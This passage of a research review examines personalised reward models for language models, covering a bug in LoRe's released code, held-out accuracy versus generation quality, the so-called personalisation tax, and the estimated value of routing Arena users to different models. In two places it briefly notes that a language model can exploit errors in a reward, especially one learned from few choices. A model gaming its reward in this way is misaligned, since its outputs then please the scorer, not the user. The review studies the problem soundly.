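In every training and test pair, the brackets and quotation marks appeared only in the rejected response, so a model only had to learn to prefer the response without brackets. All the components in V then converged on the one direction that detects this punctuation, so the basis contained no information about taste. Also, 151 of 12,999 turns had no rejected response, and the code had embedded an empty pair of brackets in its place. Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically and discarded those turns. Held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the base reward model's. They don't name the dataset at that point, but the base model's 59.0% on PRISM suggests that it was PRISM.

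The other fault is that the released code uses the wrong reference direction. LoRe has an optional penalty meant to pull its components towards the base reward model's head. The code dropped the head when loading the model, then used one column of the last linear layer it found, which is inside the final transformer block. The penalty therefore pulled the components towards an arbitrary direction, and the "base reward model" in the comparisons was not the real one. Loading the head directly fixes both problems.

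Anyone can check these faults in the public code. The claim that the formatting fault affected LoRe's published figures relies on private correspondence with LoRe's developers, and Eldagla and colleagues cite no public statement or corrected release from them. The explanation also seems incomplete. One shared direction is enough to detect brackets, so a shared reward fitted to the faulty data should also have scored about 98%, far above the published figures of 71.0% and 62.5%. The published runs may have used a different version of the code, or the fault may have affected only some of the data.

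Other reruns on PRISM also found no gain from LoRe over a shared reward. Cai and colleagues measured 63.0% for LoRe and 64.4% for the shared reward, averaged over 20 random splits, and the two performed equally well in Lee and colleagues' replication. On the TL;DR summaries, where each training user supplied 150 comparisons, Cai and colleagues measured a slightly higher score for LoRe, 68.6% against 68.1%.

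On Community Alignment, corrected LoRe did worse than the base reward model by 3.2 percentage points. It got 99.5% of its training pairs right but only 61% of test pairs, so it had mostly memorised the data. This is weak evidence about personal weights themselves, because Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without its penalty and so compared a well-regularised model with an unregularised one. They call this the setting most favourable to LoRe, but that conflicts with their own results, since a strong penalty pulling LoRe towards the corrected head should have brought it close to the head's 64%.

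### How far the null result reaches

Eldagla and colleagues say that the fitted per-user terms gave no reliable benefit in their setup, but that weaker or differently encoded individual preferences may still exist. Other work on the same data shows that such preferences do exist.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for qualities of responses that Community Alignment annotators disagree about. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of responses using a few of 32 features, and had a language model name the features. They estimated how much each feature's effect on choices varies between annotators. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs rather than lists. Most annotators prefer lists, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. The effect of paragraphs has a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 across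 annotators, while the next most divisive feature has a standard deviation of 0.22.

Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a personal weight for layout alone, learned from up to 16 of their conversations. This raised the AUC on held-out choices by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. The method learns only one number per person, on a feature already known to divide people, and starts from the population's average. Reward Basis Decomposition with eight components has to find the direction on which people differ and estimate eight numbers for each user. Movva and colleagues also learned the weights faster when they picked conversations in which the responses differed most in layout, much as PReF benefits from choosing its questions.

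The small average gain is compatible with a large effect on what some users should receive. Suppose that 18% of users prefer paragraphs by a reward gap of 0.85, so they pick paragraphs 70% of the time, all else equal, and that everyone else prefers lists. Suppose also that layout decides the order in 2% of the logged pairs, because in the rest the responses share a layout or differ more in other ways. In that 2%, a shared reward predicts the minority's choices correctly 30% of the time, and a personal reward does so 70% of the time. Switching to personal rewards then raises overall accuracy by 0.18 × 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.14 percentage points, which is less than the run-to-run variation of 0.19 in the paper's main test.

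If the system instead writes every answer in both layouts and returns the one with the highest reward, layout decides the best response to every prompt, and the shared reward gives 18% of users the wrong response each time, at a regret of 0.85. The 2% is invented, but the example shows that a null result on average accuracy can't establish that users share a best response, because accuracy depends on which pairs were logged and the best response depends on which candidates the system can produce.

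A shared reward can also personalise responses to some extent, because the embedding includes the prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled choices can learn to answer each kind of prompt in the way that the people who usually ask it prefer. This is especially likely in PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts. The population direction may therefore already capture some individual preferences, leaving less for δ_u to add.

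They also tested a less restrictive model than a linear reward. They invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which. One was an off-the-shelf model and one had a prompt describing the participant. The other two were trained further on PRISM choices, one on the pooled choices and the other with a short learned code for each participant placed before the prompt. Each code is a weighted mix of shared components, as in LoRe, but the language model can use it in ways that a linear reward can't. Participants preferred both of the further-trained models to the other two, but the personal codes added only a marginal gain over pooled training. Personal terms on PRISM are therefore weak even when they aren't linear directions in one reward model, though the codes were learned from the same few ratings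 per person, which were by then two years old.

Cai and colleagues report a gain of similar size from personal weights on PRISM. Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9%, compared with 64.4% for the shared reward with the same embeddings. Its best score, 65.3%, uses embeddings from a newer reward model, so nearly half of the 0.9-point improvement over the shared reward could come from the embeddings.

A sharper test would focus on pairs where personal taste could matter. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) selects such pairs by keeping users with at least five pairs, having a language model rate each prompt's potential for personalisation, and retaining only the pairs on which five automatic judges strongly disagree. This leaves 723 PRISM users. However, disagreement among language models may not match disagreement among people.

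Community Alignment allows a more direct check, because at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues had annotators pick one of four responses, so each pick records that person's best response among the four. A population direction gives everyone the same top response. If ten people split 5, 3, 1 and 1, it can predict at most five of their picks, and only the per-user terms could predict the rest. Researchers could fit those terms on each person's other conversations and count how often they predict who departs from the majority. Careless or arbitrary picks would account for some of the split, so the fair comparison is with predictions made using another annotator's per-user terms.

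## Do more accurate user rewards produce better responses? Two comparative studies

Most of the experiments so far judge a personalised reward by its held-out pairwise accuracy, but users see a system's responses, not its rankings of logged pairs. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and response quality, and found that accuracy poorly predicted response quality. Kang, who calls the evidence mixed, cites this study on the negative side. Earlier the same year, *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured only accuracy, but on datasets with very different amounts of disagreement between users.

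### Ranking pairs and picking the best

Suppose a user's true rewards for five responses, A to E, are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Reward model S ranks them B, A, C, D, E. It orders nine of the ten pairs correctly but returns B, with a regret of 1. Reward model T ranks them A, E, D, C, B. It correctly orders only the four pairs that contain A, fewer than the five expected from guessing, but still returns the best response.

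Which model serves the user better depends on the number of candidate responses. The table gives the user's average reward when the language model produces only some of the five responses, with every combination equally likely.

| Candidates available | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Model S (90% of pairs right) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
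| Model T (40% of pairs right) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

With two candidates, picking the best is the same task as ranking a pair, so pairwise accuracy is the right measure. With more candidates, accuracy at the top of the ranking matters more than accuracy lower down. Model S even gets worse when the fifth candidate is added, because the pool then always contains the two responses it misranks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns more generally that a larger pool makes it easier to find a response that exploits an error in the reward.

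Sixty-four candidates form 2,016 pairs. In the extreme cases, a model could get 2,015 of them right and miss the best response, or get only 63 right and find it. Errors tend to fall on pairs with similar rewards, so an accurate model that misses the best response will usually pick one that is nearly as good. But this holds only if the logged pairs resemble the responses the system has to choose from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy can mislead when they don't.

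Accuracy is also an incomplete measure when developers use the reward to train the language model. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the model is likely to produce. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that misjudging a response usually does little harm if the model rarely produces it. Underrating a common but mediocre response can even help, because training may otherwise get stuck on it for a long time. Their adjusted versions of pairwise accuracy, which count harmful errors more heavily, usually correlated better with the trained model's quality, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

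### From reward accuracy to guided generation

Rezk and colleagues compared LoRe, PReF, VPL and other personalised methods with rewards fitted to everybody's choices. They considered it too expensive to retrain a language model for each user and too slow to generate many candidates, so they used reward-guided decoding. At each step the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the system adds the token v with the highest

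log π0(v | prompt and text so far) + c × R_u(text so far, followed by v),

where c sets the influence of the reward.

Their reward accuracy is ordinary held-out pairwise accuracy for new users. They introduce policy accuracy to measure whether a reward steers generation correctly. They sum the decoding score over all tokens of each logged response and count how often the user's chosen response has a higher total than the rejected one. They generate no new responses at this stage. The table shows results on the TL;DR summaries with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

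| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Shared reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Shared reward, averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Language model without a reward | – | 64.6% |

LoRe did well on both measures. Every other method's reward made the language model worse at telling the two summaries apart. The comparison with the unguided model is not exact, because Rezk and colleagues average its score over tokens but sum the guided scores, and summing tends to favour shorter responses. LoRe's accuracy here is much higher than the 62–69% in other experiments on TL;DR, perhaps because Rezk and colleagues used a version with simple two-way differences in style.

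They summarise the agreement between the two measures with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both put the methods in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. On TL;DR, τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model, and on PRISM it ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. A τ of 0.31 means that the measures put roughly 66% of pairs of methods in the same order, and a τ of 0.08 means that they do so for 54%.

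These correlations come from only eight methods. If the two measures were unrelated, τ would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the results are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The results still show that a developer can't safely choose a method by reward accuracy alone, as the separate networks on TL;DR illustrate.

The shared reward had the highest reward accuracy on PRISM, at 64.5% on the full test set, followed by PReF at 62.7%. Rezk and colleagues used the real PRISM choices, whereas PReF's own good results came from simulated choices. Rezk and colleagues also link to a public report that a data problem affected LoRe's PRISM results, which supports the later account by Eldagla and colleagues.

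The policy accuracies on PRISM are less reliable because they use one pair from each of 139 new users, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Rezk and colleagues emphasise that VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though its reward was less accurate than the shared model's. But VPL led by at most 2 points with the two smaller language models and trailed slightly with the two larger ones.

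### Comparing generated titles with real ones

Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that the system didn't write. Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test what the system writes, using researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. The preferred response is the author's own title, and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. In an earlier version, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could recognise them by their style. The dataset has 485 training authors and 126 new ones, with about 49 pairs each.

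The system writes a title for an abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Rezk and colleagues also tried putting eight of the author's past choices in the prompt, selected at random or for similarity to the new abstract. The table shows results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
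|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| GenARM (shared, trained to score tokens) | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.2 |
| No reward or examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The shared reward is 19 percentage points more accurate than LoRe's, but the two methods' titles match the real ones equally well. PReF's reward ranks pairs no better than chance, and its titles are almost as close. Knowledge of the authors' tastes is therefore unlikely to explain why these three methods did slightly better than the unguided model. Across all the methods, τ between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.11 and −0.15, which is close to zero for so few methods.

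The experiment also shows why a reward shouldn't be used to evaluate the output it guided. GenARM scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles were slightly less similar to the real titles.

Prompting with similar examples beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points, but the result depended on the size of the language model. The best reward-guided methods were about 1.5 points ahead at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and prompting was ahead from 3 billion upwards. Even the largest models in the study are small by current standards, so the trend favours prompting at current model sizes.

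The comparison is somewhat uneven, because an example in the prompt gives the model an author's actual titles to imitate, while LoRe and PReF reduce everything known about the author to between 8 and 20 numbers. Some of the gain may also come from vocabulary rather than taste. An author's papers on similar subjects use the same technical terms, so a model could share more words with the real title just by reusing them. Testing with examples from other authors in the same field would show how much of the gain comes from this reuse.

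### More disagreement, more to gain

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. The methods include an unmodified reward model, a shared reward, a separate reward model for each user, VPL, and Personalized RM, which trains one reward model for everybody with a learned code for each user. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users. Only TL;DR contains human choices, which come from its five most active annotators. The last three rows of the table give held-out pairwise accuracy with the largest training sets.

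| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often each user agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Shared reward | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate reward for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalized RM | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Personalized RM gained 37 points over the shared reward on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues conclude that the value of personalisation depends on how much users disagree and how consistent each user is. Lee and colleagues' later results fit this conclusion, since the gain was larger for very diverse simulated users than for TL;DR annotators or PRISM participants.

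On TL;DR, a shared reward that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81–87% of the time for each annotator, far more often than the best personalised method. The main difficulty on that dataset was predicting which summary people like in general, and a better shared reward could have improved accuracy more than personal terms did.

The average also doesn't show which users benefit. For one PersonalLLM user, who agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, the shared reward predicted 35% of choices, compared with 71% for a separate reward model and 57% for Personalized RM. VPL's accuracy matched the shared reward's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, so it had probably learned nothing about the differences between them.

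Sharing data between users helped only when there was enough of it. On P-SOUPS with 1,000 training examples, separate reward models scored 74% and Personalized RM scored 55%. With 10,000 examples, Personalized RM scored 83% and the separate models scored 79%. For new users on PersonalLLM, the best method was Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a network to predict a user's choices from a few examples. It reached 83% after 30 pairs, while the shared reward scored 74%.

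Dong and colleagues put a user's past choices in the prompt and asked Llama-2-7B, an older model, to predict which response the user would choose. Its accuracy was only 48–51%. This contrasts with the results of Rezk and colleagues, who used newer chat models and had them write a title. A model may be able to imitate a person's writing but not to judge other people's writing as that person would.

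### The cost to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, a loss they call a personalisation tax. They took a reward model that was already good at both, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original reward model) | 92% | 84% |
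| P-SOUPS, shared | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, separate for each user | 82% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM, shared | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, separate for each user | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR, shared | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, separate for each user | 93% | 84% |

The separate models lost ability on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, but the shared models lost more on every dataset. The loss therefore seems to come from further training on this kind of data, and "personalisation tax" is a misleading name for it. The shared P-SOUPS model was trained on contradictory choices, which may explain why it lost the most. The separate models' safety scores fell by at most 10 points, and their only 20-point fall was on ordinary chat comparisons.

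RewardBench tests reward models, so these results don't show how often a language model would produce unsafe responses. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward learned from a few of one person's choices is more likely to contain errors that a language model can exploit. They suggest combining this reward with a shared safety model that filters the responses.

### What could hide a benefit

Defenders of personalised rewards can argue that Rezk and colleagues' benchmarks left little room for personalisation. This argument is strongest for Pref-LaMP, where the rejected title belongs to another paper. The right choice is usually the title that fits the abstract, and almost any reader would pick it. A shared reward should do well on such pairs, so its 85% accuracy is evidence about the benchmark as much as about the methods.

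A later benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. For each user's question, a language model wrote one answer that met a list of the user's stated needs and another that avoided them. For meeting those needs, human raters gave the first kind of answer an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Scores for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness were much closer, though the second kind still scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower. The best reward model picked the answer that met the user's needs 76% of the time. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation mostly did worse than general ones, but the benchmark has only one question per user, so methods that learn from a person's earlier choices could not work as intended.

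Ma, Gao and colleagues also ranked six reward models by their accuracy on the benchmark and by the quality of the answers they selected from 16 candidates. The rank correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.09 when accuracy was measured on pairs from PRISM. When they used the rewards to train a language model instead, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.14. They describe the relationship as strong, but with six models even 0.37 could easily arise by chance. Better pairs may make accuracy more informative, but accuracy does not yet reliably predict the quality of the responses.

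A lack of data may have contributed to these results, but it can't fully explain them. Rezk and colleagues' new PRISM users had an average of 14.5 pairs, and Dong and colleagues found large gains with thousands. However, Reward Basis Decomposition found no benefit even for people with at least 250 pairs, and prompting improved the titles on Pref-LaMP, where it drew on the same authors' past choices.

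The decoding method is a more serious weakness. A reward trained on complete responses may score unfinished ones inaccurately, and one wrong token can affect everything after it. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that GenARM, which is designed to score individual tokens, did no better. They didn't test the simpler method of choosing among several complete responses.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, did test this on nine datasets of text that users had written or that was specific to them. They generated 64 candidates for each prompt and compared each one with the user's reference text. The candidates included much closer matches than a single sample would give, but the best general reward model captured at most 23% of the possible improvement, and none on questions needing long answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained for this task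 captured 22–70%. No reward could capture all of the improvement, because some matches are lucky choices of words. Using a small ranking model to guide decoding was usually only as good as using it to choose among two to four complete responses, so weak decoding probably did hide part of what a good reward can achieve.

However, most of that improvement didn't come from knowing the individual user. On three datasets of product and business recommendations, Ma, Zhang and Zhao ran LoRe, PReF, VPL, GPO and another personalised method, PAL, on the same 64 candidates. They then gave each user another user's weights or examples. The scores of the selected responses changed by less than 0.1 points on the 0–100 scale, while the methods differed by about 2 points.

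They explain that the language model was given a summary of the user before writing the candidates, so all 64 were personalised to some extent. The reward was then used to pick the candidate closest to what the user would write, and one set of weights did this about as well as another. This supports Rezk and colleagues' case for putting information about the user in the prompt. It does not show how much personal weights would help if the model had no information about the user and its candidates had to cover conflicting tastes.

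## Choosing among models for a known user: the measured value of personalisation

Personal weights make little difference when every candidate response already suits the user. To measure how much they can contribute, we need candidates that differ and a way to calculate how much users gain when each gets their own best response instead of all getting the same one.

### What a personal choice is worth

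Take one prompt and two responses, and let z_u be the probability that user u prefers the first. If a system gives everyone the same response, the average probability that a user prefers what they get is at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. If it gives each user the response they are more likely to prefer, the average is E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The larger of z and 1 − z is always ½ plus the distance between z and ½, so the first average is ½ + |E[z] − ½| and the second is ½ + E|z − ½|. The gain from personalising is the difference:

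gain = E|z − ½| − |E[z] − ½|.

*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to justify training AI agents, such as shopping and travel assistants, with a separate reward for each user. The table shows this comparison for three pairs of users.

| The two users' z | Same response for both | Own response for each | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
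| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues add that the gain typically "increases with the degree of preference disagreement", but it also depends on whether users lean towards different responses. The first pair of users are three times as far apart as the third pair, but they gain nothing because both lean towards the first response. When the first response is the better common choice, the gain can also be written as E[max(0, 1 − 2z)]. Only users who lean towards the second response contribute to it, each by twice the distance between their z and ½. In the earlier layout example, 18% of users chose paragraphs over lists 70% of the time and everyone else preferred lists. Each of the 18% contributes 0.4, so the gain is 0.18 × 0.4, or about 7 percentage points.

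With more than two responses, one can make the same comparison in units of reward by taking the average of each user's highest reward and subtracting the highest average reward of any single response. On the tides prompt, A is the best common answer, with an average reward of 2.155. Giving each user their own best answer raises the average to 2.22. Half the users get a different answer, but U3 gains only 0.06 and U4 gains 0.20, so the average gain across all users is 0.065. If each user compared their personal answer with A, counting identical answers as half a win, the personal answers would win 51.6% of the time.

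### Tastes estimated from Arena votes

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) calculates such gains and win rates for real prompts. It uses 128,317 votes on English prompts from mid-2024 and mid-2025, covering 105 models. The votes come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users see anonymous responses from two randomly chosen models and can pick one, call a tie or reject both.

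The researchers modelled the reward of a response as a weighted sum of its factual accuracy (scored from 0 to 10 by a language model), thirteen features of style and tone, and terms for the model that wrote it. The weights vary from user to user and depend partly on the prompt, which they summarised in three numbers. Apart from the option to reject both responses, this is a Bradley–Terry model with personal weights.

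However, the researchers did not fit weights for any actual person. They treated every vote as independent and estimated only how widely each weight varies across the population. Their "users" are sets of weights drawn at random from those estimates.

Single votes can reveal such variation indirectly, because a feature that divides users weakens the effect of everything else on the votes. Suppose everyone gains 1 unit of reward from a longer response, while half the users gain 2 units from a table and the other half lose 2. When the responses differ only in length, users pick the longer one 73% of the time. When the longer one also has a table, users who like tables pick it 95% of the time and those who dislike them pick it 27% of the time, which averages to 61%. If nobody cared about tables, the figure would still be 73%.

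The next table shows some of the estimates for an average prompt. The last column applies the formula for the gain, in units of reward, to two responses that are otherwise identical.

| Difference between the responses | Average weight | Standard deviation across users | Users who disagree with the average | Gain from personalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is longer by one standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.01 |
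| One has a table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% | 0.24 |
| One has emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% | 0.35 |
| One has a link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% | 0.57 |

Of these four, length matters most to the average user, but personalising it gains almost nothing because nearly everyone prefers the longer response. A system that ignored individual tastes would lose the most on links, even though the average user hardly cares about them.

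Accuracy has the largest effect on votes overall. In 73% of cases, an average user picks a response that scores 7 for accuracy over one that scores 3. Users differ widely in how much weight they give accuracy, and an estimated 16% give it none. In the model, no user can prefer inaccuracy, so the choice between two responses that differ only in accuracy never needs personalising. The weight a user gives accuracy can still change which response is best when the more accurate one has a style the user dislikes.

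### Routing between ten models

To measure the value of these differences, Fradkin and colleagues collected responses to 4,916 Arena prompts from ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since surpassed all ten. A router decides which model's response a user gets. The baseline router always chooses Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest average reward of the ten.

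| Information available to the router | Average gain in reward | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and all ten responses | 0.25 | 54% |
| Prompt, all ten responses and the user's weights | 0.81 | 65% |
| Prompt only | 0.01 | 50% |
| User's weights only | 0.24 | 55% |
| Prompt and 40 of the user's past choices | 0.20 | 54% |
| Prompt and the user's weights | 0.33 | 56% |

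In the first two rows, the system generates all ten responses and then picks one. In the other four, which cover 60% of the prompts, it picks a model before generating anything.

When the router uses the user's weights, it picks a model other than Gemini for 71% of user–prompt pairs, and users would prefer the replacement 71% of the time. The models it picks average 63 on an index of general ability, compared with 70 for Gemini.

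Adding the user's weights to a router that already has the prompt and the responses provides 0.56 of the 0.81 gain, or 69%. Fradkin and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from knowing the user. However, a router that has only the weights, and assigns each user one model for all prompts, gets 30% of the gain, which suggests that weights are most useful when the router also has responses to apply them to.

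A real system would have to learn the weights. In a simulation, learning them from 40 comparisons closed 58% of the gap between the router without personal weights and the router with the true weights, and gave a win rate of 60%. The test is favourable because the simulated system starts with the correct distribution of tastes in the population.

The estimated weights don't have to be accurate. When the system learned from 40 comparisons between random pairs of models, the correlation between estimated and true weights averaged only 0.39 across components. Yet choosing one model per user with those estimates gained 0.14, nearly three-fifths of the 0.24 available with the true weights. This is partly because users barely differ on some components, such as headings, so those weights are hard to estimate but have almost no influence on the choice of model.

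### Choosing before generation

Generating ten responses and using only one takes a lot of compute, but choosing a model in advance loses most of the benefit. One reason is that a model's responses to the same prompt vary. Nine of the models answered each of 497 prompts five times. For the average user, the reward had a standard deviation of 0.56 across repeated answers. A model's advantage on particular prompts varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 0.54. A router that chooses in advance can exploit only these prompt-specific advantages.

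The 50% win rate for the prompt alone also reflects poor reward predictions. For a subset of the prompts, Fradkin and colleagues replaced the predictions with each model's average reward over four responses to the same prompt. The averages captured 47% of the gain that a router without personal weights gets from seeing the responses, compared with 5% for the predictions.

A live experiment supports a somewhat higher figure. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict how well each of 130 models would do on a given prompt. In January 2025 they entered four routers on Arena, each of which chose one of 34 models for each prompt before any response was generated. All four scored higher than the best single model. The top router scored 1,389 points to that model's 1,364, which corresponds to a win rate of about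 54%. That figure probably slightly overstates the benefit of routing, since the top router's lead over the other three could be luck. Unlike Fradkin and colleagues' figures, however, it comes from people's votes on the responses they received.

### Stating the user's preferences in the prompt

A system can change the responses instead of choosing between models. For each of 100 simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues turned the user's strongest style preferences into at most four instructions, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out emoji, and added them to 100 prompts.

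| Method | Predicted win rate against Gemini without instructions |
|---|---|
| Pick from ten models' responses with the user's weights | 65% |
| Give Gemini the user's instructions | 68% |
| Pick a model in advance, then give it the instructions | 72% |
| Pick from six models' responses, with and without instructions | 77% |

The benefit was specific to the intended user. For the average user, a response written with someone else's instructions won 49% of the time against a fresh response without instructions. Instructions based on 40 simulated comparisons achieved 63% of the gain from the true weights.

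This test is partly circular because the researchers used the same weights to write the instructions and to score the results. If a simulated user values links and Gemini adds one, the score rises. The experiment shows that Gemini can follow instructions about format without losing much accuracy, but not that people would be happier. Links alone account for 42% of the gain, and a link raises the score whether or not it works. If links did not count towards the score, the instructions would win 61% of the time, picking from ten models would win 64%, and combining the two would win 71%.

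### How well the estimates hold up

Fradkin and colleagues checked their model on 12,921 votes they had not used to fit it. Its predicted probabilities matched the actual votes fairly closely, though it was overconfident about the most one-sided pairs. It predicted the votes slightly better than a model with the same weights for every user and prompt, giving about 1.6% more probability on average to the votes people cast. That comparison combines prompt effects with user differences, so it does not show how much the user differences contributed.

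They also generated 100 artificial datasets from the fitted model and estimated the weights again. For components with a standard deviation above 0.25, the average estimate was within 5% of the true value. So if the model is correct, researchers can use votes not linked to individual users to estimate how much tastes vary.

The preference model lets users differ in how much they value a language model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and in whether they like models that reason before responding. These differences are hard to interpret as taste. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so the weights must reflect unmeasured qualities of the responses. If users differed only in these weights, 47% would need a different model from the average user's best, compared with 27% if they differed only in their style preferences.

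The most serious doubt is whether the estimated tastes are stable traits of individual users. In the example with tables, 61% of votes would also go to the longer response if every user liked tables for half their prompts and disliked them for the other half. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's tastes between votes. They assume that the differences last in all their results for personal weights.

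The gain from personalisation falls quickly if less of the variation in users' tastes is lasting. For two responses that differ only in whether they include a table, a system that knew each user's lasting taste would gain 0.24 if all the variance were lasting, 0.15 if half were, and 0.09 if a quarter were. If none were, a user's history would be useless, and the win rate would fall from 65% to the 54% available without personal weights.

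Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was only 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry model. They interpret this as strong evidence that users want different models.

Noise could produce much of the same pattern. The average person submitted 59 prompts, which works out to about six comparisons for each of the 20 models. A model that a user would prefer 60% of the time has a 46% chance of winning no more than half of six comparisons, so people with identical tastes would end up with different rankings. Both correlations come from the same people's votes, so the large gap between them must come from the ranking methods, not the users' tastes. A better test would rank the models twice for each person,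 using a different half of their votes each time. If a person's two rankings agreed with each other more than with other people's, the differences between people's rankings would at least partly reflect real differences in taste.

### Does a wider range of candidates explain the benefit?

Fradkin and colleagues tested how much the range of candidates matters by replacing the ten models' responses with ten responses from Gemini alone. The table shows how much the reward increases when a router has the user's weights as well as the prompt and the responses.

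| Responses to choose from | All from Gemini | Each from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

For any number of responses, personal weights add at least twice as much value when the responses come from different models than when they come from one. Without the weights, choosing among ten models gives a gain of 0.25, slightly less than the 0.32 from choosing among ten Gemini responses. Variety between models is therefore useful mainly when the system can choose the response that suits the user. An experiment that samples all its candidates from one model could underestimate the value of personal weights by more than half.

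However, using several models does not guarantee every kind of variety. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, tried to fine-tune language models to favour particular cultural values, using PRISM's prompts and a GPT-4o judge to choose the preferred responses. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, did little better than chance. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied responses from a single model expressed the intended value more strongly than before fine-tuning around 70–90% of the time. The 21 models' responses varied too little in values, whereas the tastes that Fradkin and colleagues estimate are mostly about format, where models differ a lot.

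So the narrow range of candidate responses may help explain why personal weights added so little on PRISM. But it can't fully explain the same result on Community Alignment. That dataset's creators deliberately made its opening responses diverse, and Eldagla and colleagues still found that per-user terms did not improve predictions.

The two studies also measure different things. Eldagla and colleagues had to learn real people's weights from their choices and then predict more of their choices. Fradkin and colleagues calculated what the weights would be worth to a system that already had them, for users whose tastes never change. Both results could be correct if tastes vary a lot from prompt to prompt but only a little from person to person. Arena's data link some votes to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, but the researchers did not use those links. Fitting weights to a person's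 earlier votes and predicting that person's votes on later visits would show how much of the estimated 65% a real system could achieve.
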